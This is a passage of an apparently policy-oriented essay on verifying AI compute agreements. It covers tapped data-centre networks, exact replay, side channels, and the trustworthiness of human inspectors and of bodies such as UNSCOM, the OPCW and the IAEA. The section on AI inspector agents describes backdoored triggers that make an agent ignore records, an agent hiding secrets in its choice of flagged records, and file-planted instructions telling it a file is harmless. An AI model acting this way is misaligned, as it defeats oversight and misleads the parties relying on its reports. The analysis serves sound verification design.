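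Storage costs more. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with every token in its own packet with 200 bytes of formatting. In a year, the inspecting party would collect 200 petabytes of hashes, and the host would keep 1,260 petabytes of original data. The host would need 45,000 hard disks, at a cost of about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the price of such a data centre. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic. Putting several tokens in each packet and hashing longer groups of packets would cut it by orders of magnitude.

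The host would want each hash to cover a longer group anyway. A hash does not reveal its contents, but anyone can guess the contents and hash the guess to check it. Models use a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in predictable formatting, the inspecting party could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one chip as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip could try every plausible sequence of about seven tokens in a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or one hash for every hundred packets.

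### Other ways out of the building

All of this depends on the taps covering every route. The easiest place to put them is the edge of the building, where few cables cross and traffic is light. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the edge of a 200,000-chip data centre costing about $9 billion would take $885,000 of equipment, even if the traffic were 100 times heavier than expected.

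Taps further inside would provide a second line of defence, but they would cost between 0.2% and 1.5% of the data centre's price, and some links are hard to tap. Many chips in the same rack exchange data over copper wires, whose signals a glass splitter cannot copy. Copying them electronically would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters. Google's pods can link more than 9,000 chips, so a host could complete a leading training run without any data crossing a tap between pods.

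A host might also avoid cables and signal by radio, sound, heat or small changes in the building's power use. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* examines defences that engineers could add to existing buildings. Cankaya's draft recommends starting with radio and power lines, which can carry the most data, and using jammers and filters. The goal is to keep hidden signals below a few kilobits a second, since stopping them completely is much harder. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but sending a thousand-word summary of what a secret model had found would take less than a minute.

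The draft also leaves out hidden data centres. A commenter pointed out that the scheme fails if a government can build sites the inspecting party does not know about, and Cankaya agreed. Chip tracking would have to deal with such sites.

### Can anyone repeat the calculation exactly?

AI chips round their results at every step, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. For example, a machine that rounds every sum to a whole number gets 101 if it adds 0.4 and 0.4, rounds the result to 1 and then adds 100. If it starts with 100 and adds 0.4 twice, it rounds down both times and gets 100. A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. A rerun under slightly different conditions can therefore give slightly different numbers, and sometimes a different word in the output.

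If auditors must tolerate such differences, a host can hide messages in its choice of words. Earlier research found that audits using approximate replay still leave room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. From this, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a fully occupied data centre with 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That rate is far higher than that of all the other remaining hidden channels combined.

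Cankaya's paper on exact replay shows that much of the apparent randomness is predictable. Cankaya ran standard software on rented Nvidia chips and got results identical to the last bit whenever the chip type, the software versions, the model, the way the model was divided among chips, and the batch size (the number of requests handled together) were the same. Only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the host would have to log one extra whole number for each step. Results still varied for some compressed models because their software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

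Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four kinds of Nvidia chip. In one test on a small language model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. An inspecting party could therefore rerun the host's work without owning or trusting the same chips.

Exact rounding can also expose hidden work, because slipping extra requests into a batch usually changes the last digits of the other requests' results. But in Cankaya's tests, batch size made no difference when the model was reading inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that removes the effect by design. Cankaya suggests an agreement could require software whose rounding reveals the batch size.

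A commenter on the draft objected that exact replay has to hold for every piece of software at once, and that any update could break it. The commenter said this burden would drive both honest and forbidden work to chips outside the scheme. Cankaya replied that standard software for running models already gives repeatable results. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them.

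If the audit room is too hard to secure, the host could instead produce a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the declared model, and the inspecting party would need no computers near the host's data. One such system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia chip to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). At that speed, a hundred chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the runs broke the rules. However, these proofs work with whole numbers and would also have to reproduce the chip's rounding, which Cankaya lists as an open problem.

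### Training is harder to audit

An agreement to slow AI development would mostly restrict training, but Cankaya tested exact replay only on finished models. In training, the chips also work backwards through the model to decide how to adjust it, and some standard software for this adds numbers in the order they arrive, so results can vary between runs. Repeatable versions exist, and Cankaya says leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable.

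Network traffic is a bigger obstacle. A few hundred chips can answer users' questions as a self-contained group with one modest outside connection, but a large training run ties together thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. If the inspecting party monitors only the connections in and out of the cluster, it sees little of this traffic. If it taps the internal network, there is far too much data to store, so it would have to record random samples. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a November survey, identified no published design for fingerprinting the numbers in transit between chips.

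Cankaya would have inspectors check the use of finished models first and rely on audits of newly trained ones until they can check training directly. This would make a secretly trained model hard to offer to the public, because its answers would not match a rerun on any permitted model. The host could still use it inside the data centre, perhaps for research, and send out only brief conclusions.

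Memory wipes would make it harder to hide an undeclared model. The inspecting party fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it back at short notice. A machine that returns them correctly and fast enough has no room left for an undeclared model. *Memory Wipes*, a report by Amodo Design, an engineering company working on AI inspection, estimates that wiping one of Nvidia's GB200 systems would take about 24 hours, mostly because disks are slow to write. Without the disks, it would take about 43 minutes. Frequent full wipes would therefore take up a lot of the host's working time.

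### Glass under a microscope

The splitters are the strongest part of the design. Each party can examine them with its own microscope, swap out a random few at short notice and take those to its own laboratory. The chain of checks can reasonably stop there, because a piece of fused glass has no program that could hide a trigger.

A splitter divides the light, so both copies are dimmer, and engineers have not yet established whether enough light remains at the highest data-centre speeds. Some of the cheaper fibre used inside data centres is unsuitable, and the host would have to replace the equipment at both ends. The host also needs to check that no faint signal travels backwards along the one-way links, which it can do with another splitter.

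### What engineers have built

Most of the individual parts exist, but nobody has put them together.

| Part | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Splitters and network taps | On sale. Germany's stock exchange uses 60 tapping devices to record trading traffic. |
| Active warden | Researchers built one from a reprogrammed network switch, for an owner who trusts it. Nobody has built one with fixed circuits. |
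| Secure Gateway Device | A software simulation that handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times slower than a typical link at a data centre's edge. |
| Exact replay | A working program for one small model and four kinds of Nvidia chip. |
| Audit room | On paper. |

Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* comes closest to a hardware test of the tap. It used a 32-core server to fingerprint live traffic arriving at up to 400 gigabits a second. The two fastest methods kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but no method kept up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. Amodo Design plans to try programmable chips, which would take up much less space than a server on every link. Cankaya and colleagues also favour these chips.

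The two fast methods also fit Cankaya's design badly, because both use a secret key. The host would need the key to check the fingerprints and might then be able to forge them, the same dilemma Simmons faced with seismometers. Amodo Design counts the key as a possible advantage, since only the inspecting party's hardware could produce a valid fingerprint if the host didn't have the key. BLAKE3, the one ordinary hash in the live test, reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets.

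### Who watches the building

Cankaya does not expect seals and tamper-proof casings to hold on their own against a capable state, so the design depends on continuous physical monitoring. Somebody has to record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch, and watch the cables, the perimeter, and any radio or sound coming from the servers. The inspecting party would install sensors that can send only an alarm. Cankaya suggests the inspectors and guards should come from different backgrounds so they can watch one another.

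The audit room needs the tightest security because the inspecting party's computers handle the host's secrets there. A leak of a few hidden bits a day could be serious from this room, though it would matter little from the main building. The room may hold only three racks of equipment, which makes it easier to guard than a whole data centre. The draft leaves open how to install the taps and audit computers securely, and how to power them without letting someone send hidden signals over the power line.

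The design therefore depends much less on chips, and much more on people, than a jointly built processor would. A guard who lets the host run one extra cable around the taps can defeat the whole system without breaking its cryptography.

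## Whether the inspectors can be trusted

A guard who ignores an extra cable betrays the inspecting party, but guards and inspectors can betray the host too. The test that Brotz applies to devices also works for people. A trustworthy inspector does everything the agreement assigns and nothing else. An inspector who spies for a government harms the host, which loses secrets it never agreed to share. Overlooking a violation because of a bribe or threat from the host harms the states that kept to the agreement. Leaking or distorting findings can harm either side, by exposing the host's secrets, accusing it falsely or clearing it when it has cheated.

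### Spying under cover of the UN in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Its early inspections worked largely because Iraq feared American force. Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999), an American television documentary, recounts how one team photographed trucks slipping out of a military base with calutrons, large magnets for enriching uranium. Another team photographed secret nuclear documents, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days until the United States threatened to intervene. In the summer of 1992, Iraq refused to let inspectors into its agriculture ministry. The Security Council did nothing, and the team left after somebody tried to stab an inspector.

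UNSCOM then began to work more like an intelligence agency. It borrowed a U-2 spy plane from the CIA, but the UN had nobody who could interpret the photographs, so UNSCOM recruited people from national intelligence services. One recruit was Scott Ritter, a former intelligence officer in the US Marines. With the permission of UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, Ritter took the photographs to Israel, where analysts added what they knew about the buildings and saw the American imagery in return.

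In 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected and revealed that UNSCOM had missed a great deal. Ritter responded with surprise inspections meant to make the Iraqis move what they were hiding. The U-2 watched from above while inspectors listened to Iraqi radio traffic. According to Frontline, the CIA supplied their listening devices. According to Time, inspectors carried scanners from Israel's Mossad in backpacks. By the end of 1997, UNSCOM's leaders worried that an Iraqi search would expose them.

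The security organisation that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded Saddam. Any intercept that helped inspectors follow the weapons could therefore help a foreign government find him, even if every inspector was honest.

American agencies ran at least two eavesdropping operations. The Clinton administration confirmed one, which intercepted coded radio transmissions at UNSCOM's request. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the Americans gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest.

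UNSCOM apparently did not know that the United States was using its monitoring equipment to spy on the Iraqi military. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi weapons sites, and staff had to drive out to collect the tapes until 1996, when the United States installed radio relays that sent the pictures to Baghdad. American technicians hid antennas in the relays to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to a Washington Post report of 2 March 1999 summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. These messages had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate. UNSCOM's head Rolf Ekeus, his successor Richard Butler and the UN secretary-general all denied knowing about the operation, and the White House and State Department would not comment directly. The relays failed the test of having only the agreed functions, and UNSCOM had relied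 on the supplier instead of checking them.

The press reports of spying made it much harder to send inspectors back to Iraq, though they did not end the inspections. Iraq had accused American inspectors of spying and expelled them in 1997, then banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October. The inspectors left on 16 December, just before American and British air strikes, and the first detailed newspaper reports of spying appeared three weeks later. Butler insisted that UNSCOM had "absolutely not" helped anyone spy, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999), but within a month he had announced that he would leave when his term ended. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Inspectors did not return until November 2002.

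Former colleagues disagreed about who was to blame. Ritter said the United States had taken over the commission and used his team's findings to choose bombing targets. Butler doubted this. David Kay, who had led the early nuclear inspections, called working with intelligence agencies "a bargain with the devil" but blamed Iraq's obstruction for UNSCOM's troubles. He thought Ritter's revelations had effectively finished the commission. Kay is right that Iraq was cheating long before anyone installed the relays. But because of the hidden antennas, a government that had lied for years now had a true complaint, which countries that wanted the inspections to end could use.

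### The Douma leaks

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an alleged chemical attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the treaty banning such weapons, sent a fact-finding mission. In its final report, in March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, but its mandate did not allow it to say who.

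Two months later, an activist website published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. Henderson thought somebody had probably placed the two gas cylinders at the scene by hand, which implied that rebels had staged the attack. Brendan Whelan, the main author of the mission's first draft, also accused the OPCW of manipulating the investigation.

Whelan (2026) says that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He says it also omitted that certain chlorinated chemicals were no more common in samples from the site than in nature. When Whelan wrote to the director-general, he received a reminder of his secrecy agreement. When two former colleagues passed on a later message, the director-general's office told them not to engage with him. Whelan also says that the official who controlled access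 to the director-general had represented France at the OPCW when France bombed Syria in response to Douma.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) found that Henderson was not a member of the mission. Against instructions, he had engaged university professors and given them a USB drive containing information from the OPCW's highest secrecy category. Whelan had agreed to the published interim report in writing and left before the mission did most of its analysis. The investigators did not find enough evidence that either man had sent the assessment to the website. After a two-year investigation, a separate OPCW team attributed the attack to at least one Syrian air force helicopter in 2023.

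The International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff disputes at international bodies, later ordered the OPCW to reverse its sanction against Whelan and pay him damages. Whelan regards this as vindication and says the OPCW's own submissions confirmed that it had withheld evidence. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026), which is highly critical of both dissenters, replies that the case concerned disciplinary procedure, not what happened in Douma. It puts the award at €20,000, compared with the €350,000 Whelan had sought.

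The OPCW has the stronger case on the attack itself, because its later investigators had much more evidence than either dissenter had seen. Its treatment of Whelan is harder to defend. If the mission left out expert opinion it had sought, it should have explained why. Refusing to talk to a critic also made a leak more likely. The OPCW keeps its witnesses and outside experts anonymous for their protection, so the public could not easily judge who was right. Russia, Syria's ally, took up the dissenters' claims and convened a UN meeting at which Henderson spoke by video.

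Compute inspectors would have even less freedom to explain themselves, since their evidence would include companies' code. An inspectorate could reduce the pressure to leak by attaching dissenting opinions to its confidential reports, so that member governments would learn of a disagreement before the press did.

### Choosing and restricting inspectors

Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, tried to keep it from becoming another UNSCOM, the commission it replaced. MacAskill reports in *Blix offers assurances on 'spies'* that only a quarter of Blix's 270 staff had worked for UNSCOM. The staff came from 44 countries, about three times as many as before, and only a tenth were American. Most UNSCOM inspectors had been paid by their own governments, whereas UNMOVIC paid all its staff from Iraqi oil money held by the UN and recruited about half of them through advertisements. When Iraq's foreign minister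 asked for a guarantee that there would be no more spies, Blix refused, saying the Iraqis would not have believed it anyway.

Multinational teams make it harder for one government to control an inspection, but a team from 44 countries may contain agents of several governments. Changing who pays the inspectors doesn't stop one of them from secretly taking a second salary.

The UN panel that reviewed UNSCOM's work recommended a stricter rule, under which governments would supply intelligence to the inspectors and get none back, apart from the discussion needed to clarify it (Amorim 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, objects that inspectors who find a suspicious foreign part need to ask the supplier's government about it. Compute inspectors would have the same problem with smuggled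 chips, because they could not trace a serial number without sharing it. A rule could let inspectors share serial numbers but nothing about what the chips were doing.

Many agreements also let the host refuse particular inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can strike names from the list of proposed inspectors, but it cannot remove anyone from a team after being notified of that team's inspection. Without this limit, a host could veto whoever knew the site best. Even advance refusals can weaken an inspectorate, as when Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors in 2023.

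Hosts also provide escorts, who can stop an inspector from wandering off or attaching a device. They can also delay inspectors or steer them away from evidence. Butler told Frontline that Iraq fielded ten people for every UNSCOM inspector.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection. The host may protect unrelated secrets by removing papers, covering equipment and logging off computers, which is called managed access. A dishonest host can hide evidence the same way, so the convention also provides for inspectors to choose a sample of buildings at random. In a data centre, they could choose racks. A forbidden run on 2,000 of a data centre's 200,000 chips would occupy about 1% of the racks. Uncovering 300 racks at random would give inspectors at least a 95% chance of seeing at least one used for the run, though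 they would still have to recognise what they saw.

### What fits in a pocket

An AI inspector could steal a model more easily than a warhead inspector could steal a warhead, because a one-terabyte model fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Copying it at 100 megabytes a second would take less than three hours. Copying source code, which is far smaller, could take less than a second. An inspector could also bring in a device, such as a tiny radio transmitter or a memory stick containing malicious software.

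The host would therefore want to search inspectors on the way in and out, ban phones and forbid them to connect anything to a server. Inspectors could still do most physical inspection under these rules, because counting chips, tracing cables and examining glass splitters do not require a password. They would need tools, however, and each side would suspect tools supplied by the other. Inspectors could draw tools at random from a stock sealed by both sides, as they would draw network taps.

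Searching inspectors cannot reveal what they remember. If an inspector sees a new training method on an engineer's whiteboard, remembering a few sentences might save a rival months of work. Inspectors with enough expertise to recognise suspicious code can also recognise ideas worth stealing. The simplest protection is to give the people who examine cables no access to code, and to keep the people who see code in a sealed room with a very narrow question to answer.

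Bribery is a danger to the inspecting party, and searches do not prevent it. The 200,000-chip data centre in Cankaya's estimate costs about $9 billion, so a $10 million bribe would add about 0.1% to that cost. A host can also threaten inspectors who live on its territory or have relatives there.

A two-person rule, which forbids anybody to work alone, makes both spying and bribery harder. Suppose five inspectors out of a hundred are corrupt. If the inspectorate pairs them at random, the chance that both members of a pair are corrupt is

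(5/100) × (4/99) ≈ 1 in 495

With 1,000 shifts a year, two corrupt inspectors would be paired about twice a year. With teams of three, all three would be corrupt about once in sixteen years. These estimates assume that nobody can arrange the pairings and that honest inspectors notice what their partners do. Two corrupt inspectors may also work for different governments and be as wary of each other as of everyone else. As a separate check, the inspectorate can send another randomly chosen team to repeat some inspections without seeing the original findings.

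### Oaths, interviews and whistleblowers

The OPCW's secrecy agreements bind staff even after they leave, which should discourage honest inspectors from talking to journalists. The agreements do little to deter spies whose governments will protect them. They can also keep inspectors from speaking up when they see a colleague break the rules, so an inspectorate needs a safe way for staff to report misconduct.

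Ritter told Frontline that he had taken suspicions of American spying to UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, who was American. By Ritter's account, Duelfer warned him to stop digging or face trouble with the FBI. A better system would let inspectors report such suspicions to someone from another country and outside their chain of command. Amorim's panel suggested a supervisory commission that could hear Iraq's complaints about inspectors. Such a commission could hear inspectors' complaints too. It would have to expect false complaints, since a host country could accuse a good inspector of spying to get rid of them.

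Baker and colleagues discuss whistleblowing mainly as a way for the host's own employees to reveal violations. They favour programmes with a narrow scope that keep reports out of public view. Such a programme could also act as a check on the inspectors. A technician who saw an inspector ignore an unlisted cable could report it without knowing whether the inspector had been bribed or had made a mistake. But the technician would remain under the host's power. The inspecting party could offer to resettle whistleblowers abroad, but a host might regard that as an attempt to recruit its engineers.

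Inspectors can interview employees directly and compare their answers. A hidden training run needs many people to keep it going, and they would find it hard to all tell the same false story. Baker and colleagues think better lie detection might help but warn that governments could abuse it. An interviewer could also use the sessions to collect trade secrets or find somebody to recruit. The parties could agree on the questions in advance, but that would give employees time to rehearse.

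### Sending code instead of people

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that code can be a better inspector than a person. People remember what they see, but a program can examine the host's secrets while keeping only what its task requires and transmitting only the agreed answer. Both parties can read every byte of the program before it runs. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has demonstrated the idea with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, an AI company. The three inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one of them without showing each other the data.

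That experiment relied on the chip security feature Confidential Computing. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models but not for secrets that a great power is determined to steal. He would protect those with a very secure data centre that both sides oversee. Also, reading a program is useful only if the computer actually runs it. Britain's engineers read Huawei's source code for years without being able to match it to the software in British networks.

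Somebody has to install the computers, check the wiring and guard the room, as in Cankaya's design. Harack's approach greatly reduces what people need to see. A guard who never handles a model or a customer's data has much less to sell to a rival. But the guard can still let an accomplice near the equipment, so the host and the inspecting party would both have to keep watch.

### When the inspector is an AI model

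The AI "inspector agents" in Cankaya's design would screen millions of records a day, far more than a trusted staff could read. Engineers can erase an agent's memory after each session, and nobody can coerce it by threatening family members, as they could a human inspector. But either party could have trained a hidden trigger into its model. The host's agent might ignore any record that contained a particular phrase, while the inspecting party's agent might use its reports to leak what it had read.

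A hash can confirm that the AI model in the audit room is the one both parties tested, and an exact rerun can confirm that it produced a given verdict. Neither check can show whether training gave the model hidden behaviors. The parties could mix known violations into the records and count how many the model catches. This would measure its ordinary mistakes, but it would probably miss a behavior that appears only in response to a specific trigger, just as factory tests can miss a hardware Trojan.

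Letting the host study the model would help it look for triggers, but the host could also practise until its forbidden work passed inspection. Harack makes a similar point about any test whose contents the host knows. The host or its users also wrote the records, so somebody could hide an instruction in a file telling the agent to treat the whole file as harmless.

An inspector's reports can leak secrets. Suppose the inspecting party's agent reads a million records a day and may flag 1,000 for investigation. If the list of flagged records leaves the audit room, the agent can hide about 11,000 bits a day in its choice of records, enough for more than forty 256-bit encryption keys.

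Each party could run its own agent on the same records. The agents would often disagree, because deciding whether a conversation helped somebody plan a cyberattack is less clear-cut than rerunning a calculation. If an alarm needed both agents' agreement, the host's agent could block it. If either agent could raise an alarm alone, the inspecting party's agent could leak secrets through false alarms. A third country's agent could break ties, but somebody might have rigged that agent too.

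The parties could instead keep disputed records in the audit room and have people settle the disputes. At ten minutes each, 1,000 disputes a day would take 21 people working eight hours a day. These people would read private conversations and perhaps the host's code, so the parties would have to vet, search and watch them like other inspectors, and agree on an organisation to employ them.

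## Whether a neutral organisation can be trusted

The usual model for such an organisation is the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. States founded it in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, a job the agency calls safeguards. By June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements with the IAEA. An inspectorate is neutral if it applies the same rules to every host and no member can dictate what it finds. The IAEA has good ways to make sure it can trust its instruments, but it depends on its members for almost everything else.

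### Seals, cameras and an imagined opponent

Inspectors visit a site only now and then, so they leave behind devices such as seals. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container since the last visit, though it does not keep anybody out. The IAEA's handbook, *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), describes one widely used kind, a metal cap with random scratches and smears of solder on the inside. The agency records these marks before an inspector attaches the cap, and checks them against the record when the cap comes back to Vienna. To hide a broken seal, a host would have to reproduce the marks on a replacement. At the time of the handbook, staff checked about 20,000 caps a year.

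An electronic seal sends a pulse of light through a loop of glass fibre about eight times a second. To open the loop unnoticed, someone would have to cut and rejoin a fibre nine thousandths of a millimetre thick between two pulses, and the agency knows of no way to do this. If anyone drills into the case, the seal erases its cryptographic keys.

Cameras record what happens between visits. There are about 1,000 of them at 170 sites according to the handbook, and more than 1,400 according to a later IAEA article. They take pictures often enough to catch a moving item at least twice, which shows which way it went. Where material is hard to reach, the agency often covers the likely escape routes with two devices, such as a seal and a camera, so that no single trick would defeat both.

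Outside specialists search every approved type of seal for weaknesses. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009) advises testers to imagine an opponent that has a state's resources, knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys, and probably has a copy to practise on. The opponent can make an exact replacement for any case it damages, and it may know software flaws that nobody has published. A host with its own chip industry would fit this description well. Tolk and Zendel add that, without adequate protection, the only valid answer to whether anyone has ever tampered with the equipment is "I don't know".

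### Borrowing the operator's instruments

Some nuclear plants are so automated that the IAEA cannot sensibly install separate instruments. In one system, 142 neutron detectors track plutonium powder as it moves through the plant. The operator owns the detectors and shares them with the agency. Sharing saves money and reduces inspectors' exposure to radiation, but it gives the operator exact knowledge of the instruments that are supposed to catch it cheating.

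The agency therefore seals the shared equipment, and the operator may not open it without an inspector present, even to fix a fault. Only the agency may install software updates. Operators resent this, and Tolk and Zendel report that they often ask, "Why don't you trust us?" Tolk and Zendel answer that the agency has to treat operators as potential adversaries, because the trust they want would let them alter the data. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, also accept that authentication severely limits the operator's access.

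The IAEA also withholds its readings until the operator has declared how much material it has. One instrument measures the plutonium in a canister to within 0.85%. An operator who learned that it was reading 0.8% too high could remove 80 grams from every ten-kilogram canister without the instrument showing a loss. A hundred canisters would yield eight kilograms, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Similarly, a data-centre host that found out early which records the inspecting party had sampled could describe only those truthfully.

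Data centres already have power meters, network switches and software that logs every job, and inspectors could share them on similar terms. But few hosts would wait for an inspector before repairing a broken switch. Sharing would work better if engineers planned for it during design. Tolk and Zendel warn that adding authentication to a finished design is expensive and may be impossible. Companies are building large data centres now, before any agreement sets out what inspectors will need.

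### One speck of dust, several laboratories

Since 1996, inspectors have also wiped surfaces in nuclear facilities with cotton cloths and sent the cloths to the agency's clean laboratory outside Vienna. A uranium particle a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about ten billion atoms, enough to show whether the uranium has been enriched. The laboratory gives each sample a code that hides where it came from, screens it, and sends portions to approved laboratories in several states for closer analysis.

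This arrangement makes it hard for a laboratory to falsely incriminate or clear a particular country. The analysts do not know whose dust they are testing, and a false result would disagree with the results from other laboratories. The hosts still have to trust the IAEA staff who assign the codes and divide the samples.

An AI inspectorate could check hardware by taking network taps at random, giving them coded labels and sending them to laboratories in several countries, along with a few doctored taps to test the analysts. It could not do the same with records of AI training, because a company's code would reveal whose it was whatever the label, and every additional laboratory would be another place from which it could leak.

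### What the members supply

In 2014, safeguards received €131 million of the IAEA's regular budget of €341.6 million, according to the IAEA (2015). Members gave a further €31.8 million voluntarily, so about a fifth of safeguards funding depended on donors' willingness to give. Two-thirds of the members voting must approve the regular budget, and the United States pays about a quarter of it.

Governments also supply technology through national support programmes. In 1999, Sandia National Laboratories demonstrated secure internet links between Finland and the IAEA, with funding from the United States. The links replaced a method that had cost tens of thousands of dollars, and the agency now commonly uses them. American engineers developed the metal cap seal for domestic use before the IAEA adopted it. When the agency wanted a better seal, Sandia's researchers based their work on its published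 requirements, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Sandia also tests safeguards equipment for weaknesses. Such a tester can be independent of the IAEA but not of the United States, whose nuclear weapons Sandia helps to design. Many host countries have accepted equipment tested by Sandia because few have nuclear secrets that interest Washington as much as China's AI models would. Giving a neutral agency an American network tap would not reassure a Chinese host unless Chinese engineers could also check the tap.

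Member states also supply the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with intelligence. The agency buys satellite images but has no spies. Before the 1991 Gulf War, it missed a secret Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, even though part of it was at a site its inspectors visited regularly. Afterwards it relied more on tips from governments. In early 2003, the United States gave it documents that appeared to show Iraq arranging to buy uranium from Niger. President George W. Bush had already told Congress, citing British intelligence, that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

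IAEA staff compared the names, dates and signatures with public records. One letter carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office more than a decade earlier. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic. An American-led coalition invaded Iraq thirteen days later.

The episode is good evidence of the agency's independence, since its staff publicly contradicted their largest funder on the eve of a war. They could do so only because they had the documents, which the United States took weeks to hand over. A forged record of a secret AI training run might be harder to expose. If the host had given inspectors hashes of its declared jobs, neither a forgery nor a genuine record of an undeclared job would match any of them. Inspectors would need evidence from the chips or the staff to tell the two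 apart.

### How inspections stopped in Iran

Intelligence also led inspectors to sites at the centre of the IAEA's long dispute with Iran. In December 2015 the agency's Board of Governors closed its inquiry into Iran's past nuclear work, after Iran had agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In 2018 Israel said its agents had taken an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran, and it identified a warehouse at nearby Turquzabad as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took surface samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium. The agency could therefore confirm the uranium without relying on Israel, but it says Iran has never credibly explained the particles.

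In September 2023, Iran barred several inspectors who specialised in uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country (*IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, 2023). He conceded that the safeguards agreement formally allowed it. Iran's foreign ministry told reporters that the country was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to The Jordan Times.

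On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), finds that Iran repeatedly failed to cooperate over undeclared material at several sites. It also finds that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons, but it does not accuse Iran of diverting any. Iran replied that it would open another enrichment plant, according to the German broadcaster DW.

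Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. Iranian officials said the resolution had served as a pretext for the attack and condemned the agency's "silence" about the strikes, according to L'Orient Today. In early July, President Masoud Pezeshkian put into effect a law that suspended cooperation with the agency and required Tehran's approval for any inspection, according to Reuters (2025). The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says the law banned new cameras, access for inspectors, and reporting.

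The Stimson Center says Iran expelled the IAEA's inspectors on 4 July, but the IAEA (2025) reported that it had decided by the end of June to withdraw them all for their safety. The difference matters because Iran now cites the withdrawal as evidence that inspection was impossible.

Iran and the IAEA agreed in September 2025 on how to resume inspections. When UN sanctions returned later that month, Iran said it would suspend the arrangement, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. Inspectors still got back into many of the sites that the war had not damaged, Grossi told the Board in November (IAEA, 2025). Russia objected that nothing in Grossi's report called for a new resolution (*Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025). The Board passed one anyway, and Iran formally cancelled the arrangement, according to Arms Control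 Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 9 September, during the war, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) notes that one of the 35 members did not vote because it was behind on its dues.

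| Board resolution on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025: finds a breach of obligations | 19 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| November 2025: demands full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| September 2026: reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored all three resolutions, and China and Russia voted against all three.

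By November 2026 the agency knew very little about Iran's most sensitive material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. According to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026), the agency had been unable since the June 2025 bombing to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Its guidelines call for monthly checks. Grossi has said the uranium could be enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. The agency also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors had been due to visit on the day the bombing began.

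### Who is right about Iran
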